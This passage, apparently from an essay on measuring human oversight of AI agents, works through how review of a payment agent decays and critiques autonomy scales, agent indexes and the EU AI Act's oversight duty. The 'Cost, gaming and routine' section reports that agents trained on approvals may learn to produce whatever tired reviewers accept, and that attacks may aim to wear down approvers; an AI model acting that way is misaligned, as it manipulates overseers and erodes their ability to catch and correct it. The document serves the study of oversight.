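The measurements can be combined into a rough estimate of how often people would stop a harmful action:

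chance of stopping it = share reviewed × chance of spotting the fault × chance of acting in time

Suppose that when the company introduces its payment agent, a clerk looks at every payment, spots 60 per cent of the harmful ones, and can block 90 per cent of those before the money is gone:

1.0 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, or 54 per cent.

Over the next year, the company stops sending small payments to the clerk, who now sees 40 per cent of them. The clerk takes on other work and spots half as many faults as before. A faster payment service leaves time to block only half of the payments that the clerk does question:

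0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6 per cent.

The company's policy still says that a human is in the loop. No single change looks disastrous, because any one alone would have left the chance of stopping a harmful payment between 22 and 30 per cent. Three managers could each have approved one change for good reasons.

The fall from 54 to 6 per cent doesn't by itself prove that the company made a mistake. Out of 100 harmful payments, 46 would have got through at first and 94 a year later. If the agent has improved enough to attempt only 40 harmful payments instead of 100, about 38 will get through, fewer than the original 46. The company might accept that, but it should know that it now depends almost entirely on the agent.

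The calculation needs the share of harmful actions that are reviewed, which can differ a lot from the share of all actions reviewed. If the 40 per cent of payments the clerk sees include 90 per cent of the harmful ones, the result is 13.5 per cent rather than 6. Agents sometimes choose when to involve a person. Anthropic reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but acknowledges that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

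Each factor also has to be measured only in cases that passed the previous one, because a fault that takes longer to spot leaves less time to act. The Tornado crew had about a minute but almost no way to spot the error, while Echo Battery had the right flight data but no time to open it. In both cases one factor was close to zero, so the others made little difference.

### What would existing tools have missed?

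Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents by the role they leave to the user. At level 1 the user is an operator who directs the work. The user is a collaborator at level 2, a consultant at level 3 and an approver at level 4, who is needed only when the agent gets stuck or needs approval. At level 5 the user is an observer whose only control is an emergency off switch. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), such scales go back to one Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment.

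Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy regardless of how capable it is. They propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may run, and that the developer renew the certificate whenever the model, the tools or the setting changes. This rule would have forced a review of Patriot's missile defence upgrades but missed the training cuts, because operators who could no longer judge what to approve would still have counted as approvers, leaving the level unchanged. Their proposed test has a similar gap. It adds human help step by step until the agent completes its tasks, which shows how much help the agent needs but not whether the helper would notice a mistake. They do list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an unsolved problem at level 4.

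Level numbers can also confuse people who use different scales. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), an agent at level A3 works under supervision, and its actions need approval, a way to undo them or some other protection. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an A3 agent carries out consequential actions by itself within set limits. A register that describes the arrangement in words avoids this confusion.

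*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the most recent edition, describes 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It identifies a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them but none for four others, even though those four act autonomously. Some web-browsing agents gave users no easy way to step in once a task had started. The index relied on public information and did not test how the agents behaved. It found no information for 135 of 240 entries about safety.

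An index like this is useful to someone choosing a product, but it would not have shown the change in how crews used Patriot. Patriot had an automatic mode and a way to abort a missile in both 1984 and 2003, so its entry could have stayed the same while automatic mode went from discouraged to routine. Incident databases are not much better at recording such changes. Wang and colleagues found that reports rarely documented what approvals an agent had needed. They concluded that what users can see, stop and undo depends on both the model and how an organisation sets up the agent.

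Developers' own reports, such as Anthropic's on Claude Code, come closest to showing drift because they describe what users do. If the Army had published how many hours its batteries spent in automatic mode each year, people outside the units could have seen the practice spread. But crews rarely engaged anything, so a record with no vetoes would have looked like proof that the system was reliable, when it might have meant that crews couldn't tell when to veto an engagement. Developers also decide what to publish, and they can't see checks that customers carry out later in their own systems.

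Anthropic argues that governments should ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action. Anthropic sells agents, so this position suits its business, but the evidence on how people respond to approval prompts supports it. There must also be a way to measure whether people can monitor and intervene, or the standard will become as vague as "positive human control".

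### The European Union's oversight duty

The current text of the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education and credit, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

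Companies were supposed to comply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, National Law Review reports. The date for AI built into products such as medical devices is now 2 August 2028. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards explaining how to comply, according to Data Protection Report (2026). Agents will therefore take on new work for at least another year before the duty applies, and many, including most coding agents, probably won't count as high-risk.

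The Act doesn't cover military systems, but a similar rule might have helped Patriot's crews by requiring the manufacturer to help them understand the system's limits, possibly including the kinds of aircraft it tended to mislabel. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, so the training cuts could have been a breach. But Article 14 doesn't require anyone to test whether those people catch errors. Like the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, it is mainly about what a design lets people do. The Army could have pointed to a trained crew, a screen and an abort button, and an inspector who didn't test the crew with planted errors would have had little reason to object.

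### Cost, gaming and routine

All of this takes time, which people use agents to save. A company can limit that time by registering only judgments where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. Measuring oversight may also save money. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To make the results equally reliable, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's, a difference of 960 reviews on 10,000 tasks. At an assumed five minutes per review, a buyer who compared only accuracy could miss a saving of 80 hours.

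A more serious objection is that people will game the measures. A clerk who must spend 30 seconds on each payment can open it and wait without reading it, and one with a quota of refusals will refuse harmless payments. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could use to judge performance. Planted errors are harder to game, but reviewers may learn to recognise them, and managers can make them easier to spot, as planners did with events in the Army's 2006 software test. It would help to report results for whole teams, keep them out of pay decisions, and have the errors planted by someone who gains nothing from a good score.

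Agents could distort the measures too. Mitchell and colleagues point out that if developers train agents on users' approvals, agents may learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to wear down the people who approve an agent's actions. For both reasons, a company should not treat a high approval rate as evidence that an agent is safe.

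Reviews of the register can also become routine, with reviewers accepting a little more each time, as NASA's did with the shuttle's seals. Reviewers should therefore compare each new figure with the one from when the agent was introduced, not just with last year's. In the payment example, a fall from 8 to 6 per cent would look minor to someone who had forgotten that the figure was originally 54. If an approval expires and nobody renews it, the agent should go back to asking for permission. That will annoy people, and some organisations will respond by renewing everything automatically, but they will still have to name someone who approved the renewals.

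The measurements may also show that people can't do the job, however well an organisation trains them. Hawley came close to this conclusion about Patriot in 2017. If reviewers still miss most planted errors after better training and with a better display, the company should write "nobody" in the column for who makes that judgment. It can then protect itself in ways that don't depend on a clerk's attention, such as capping what the agent can pay or delaying payments to new bank accounts until someone has telephoned the supplier.
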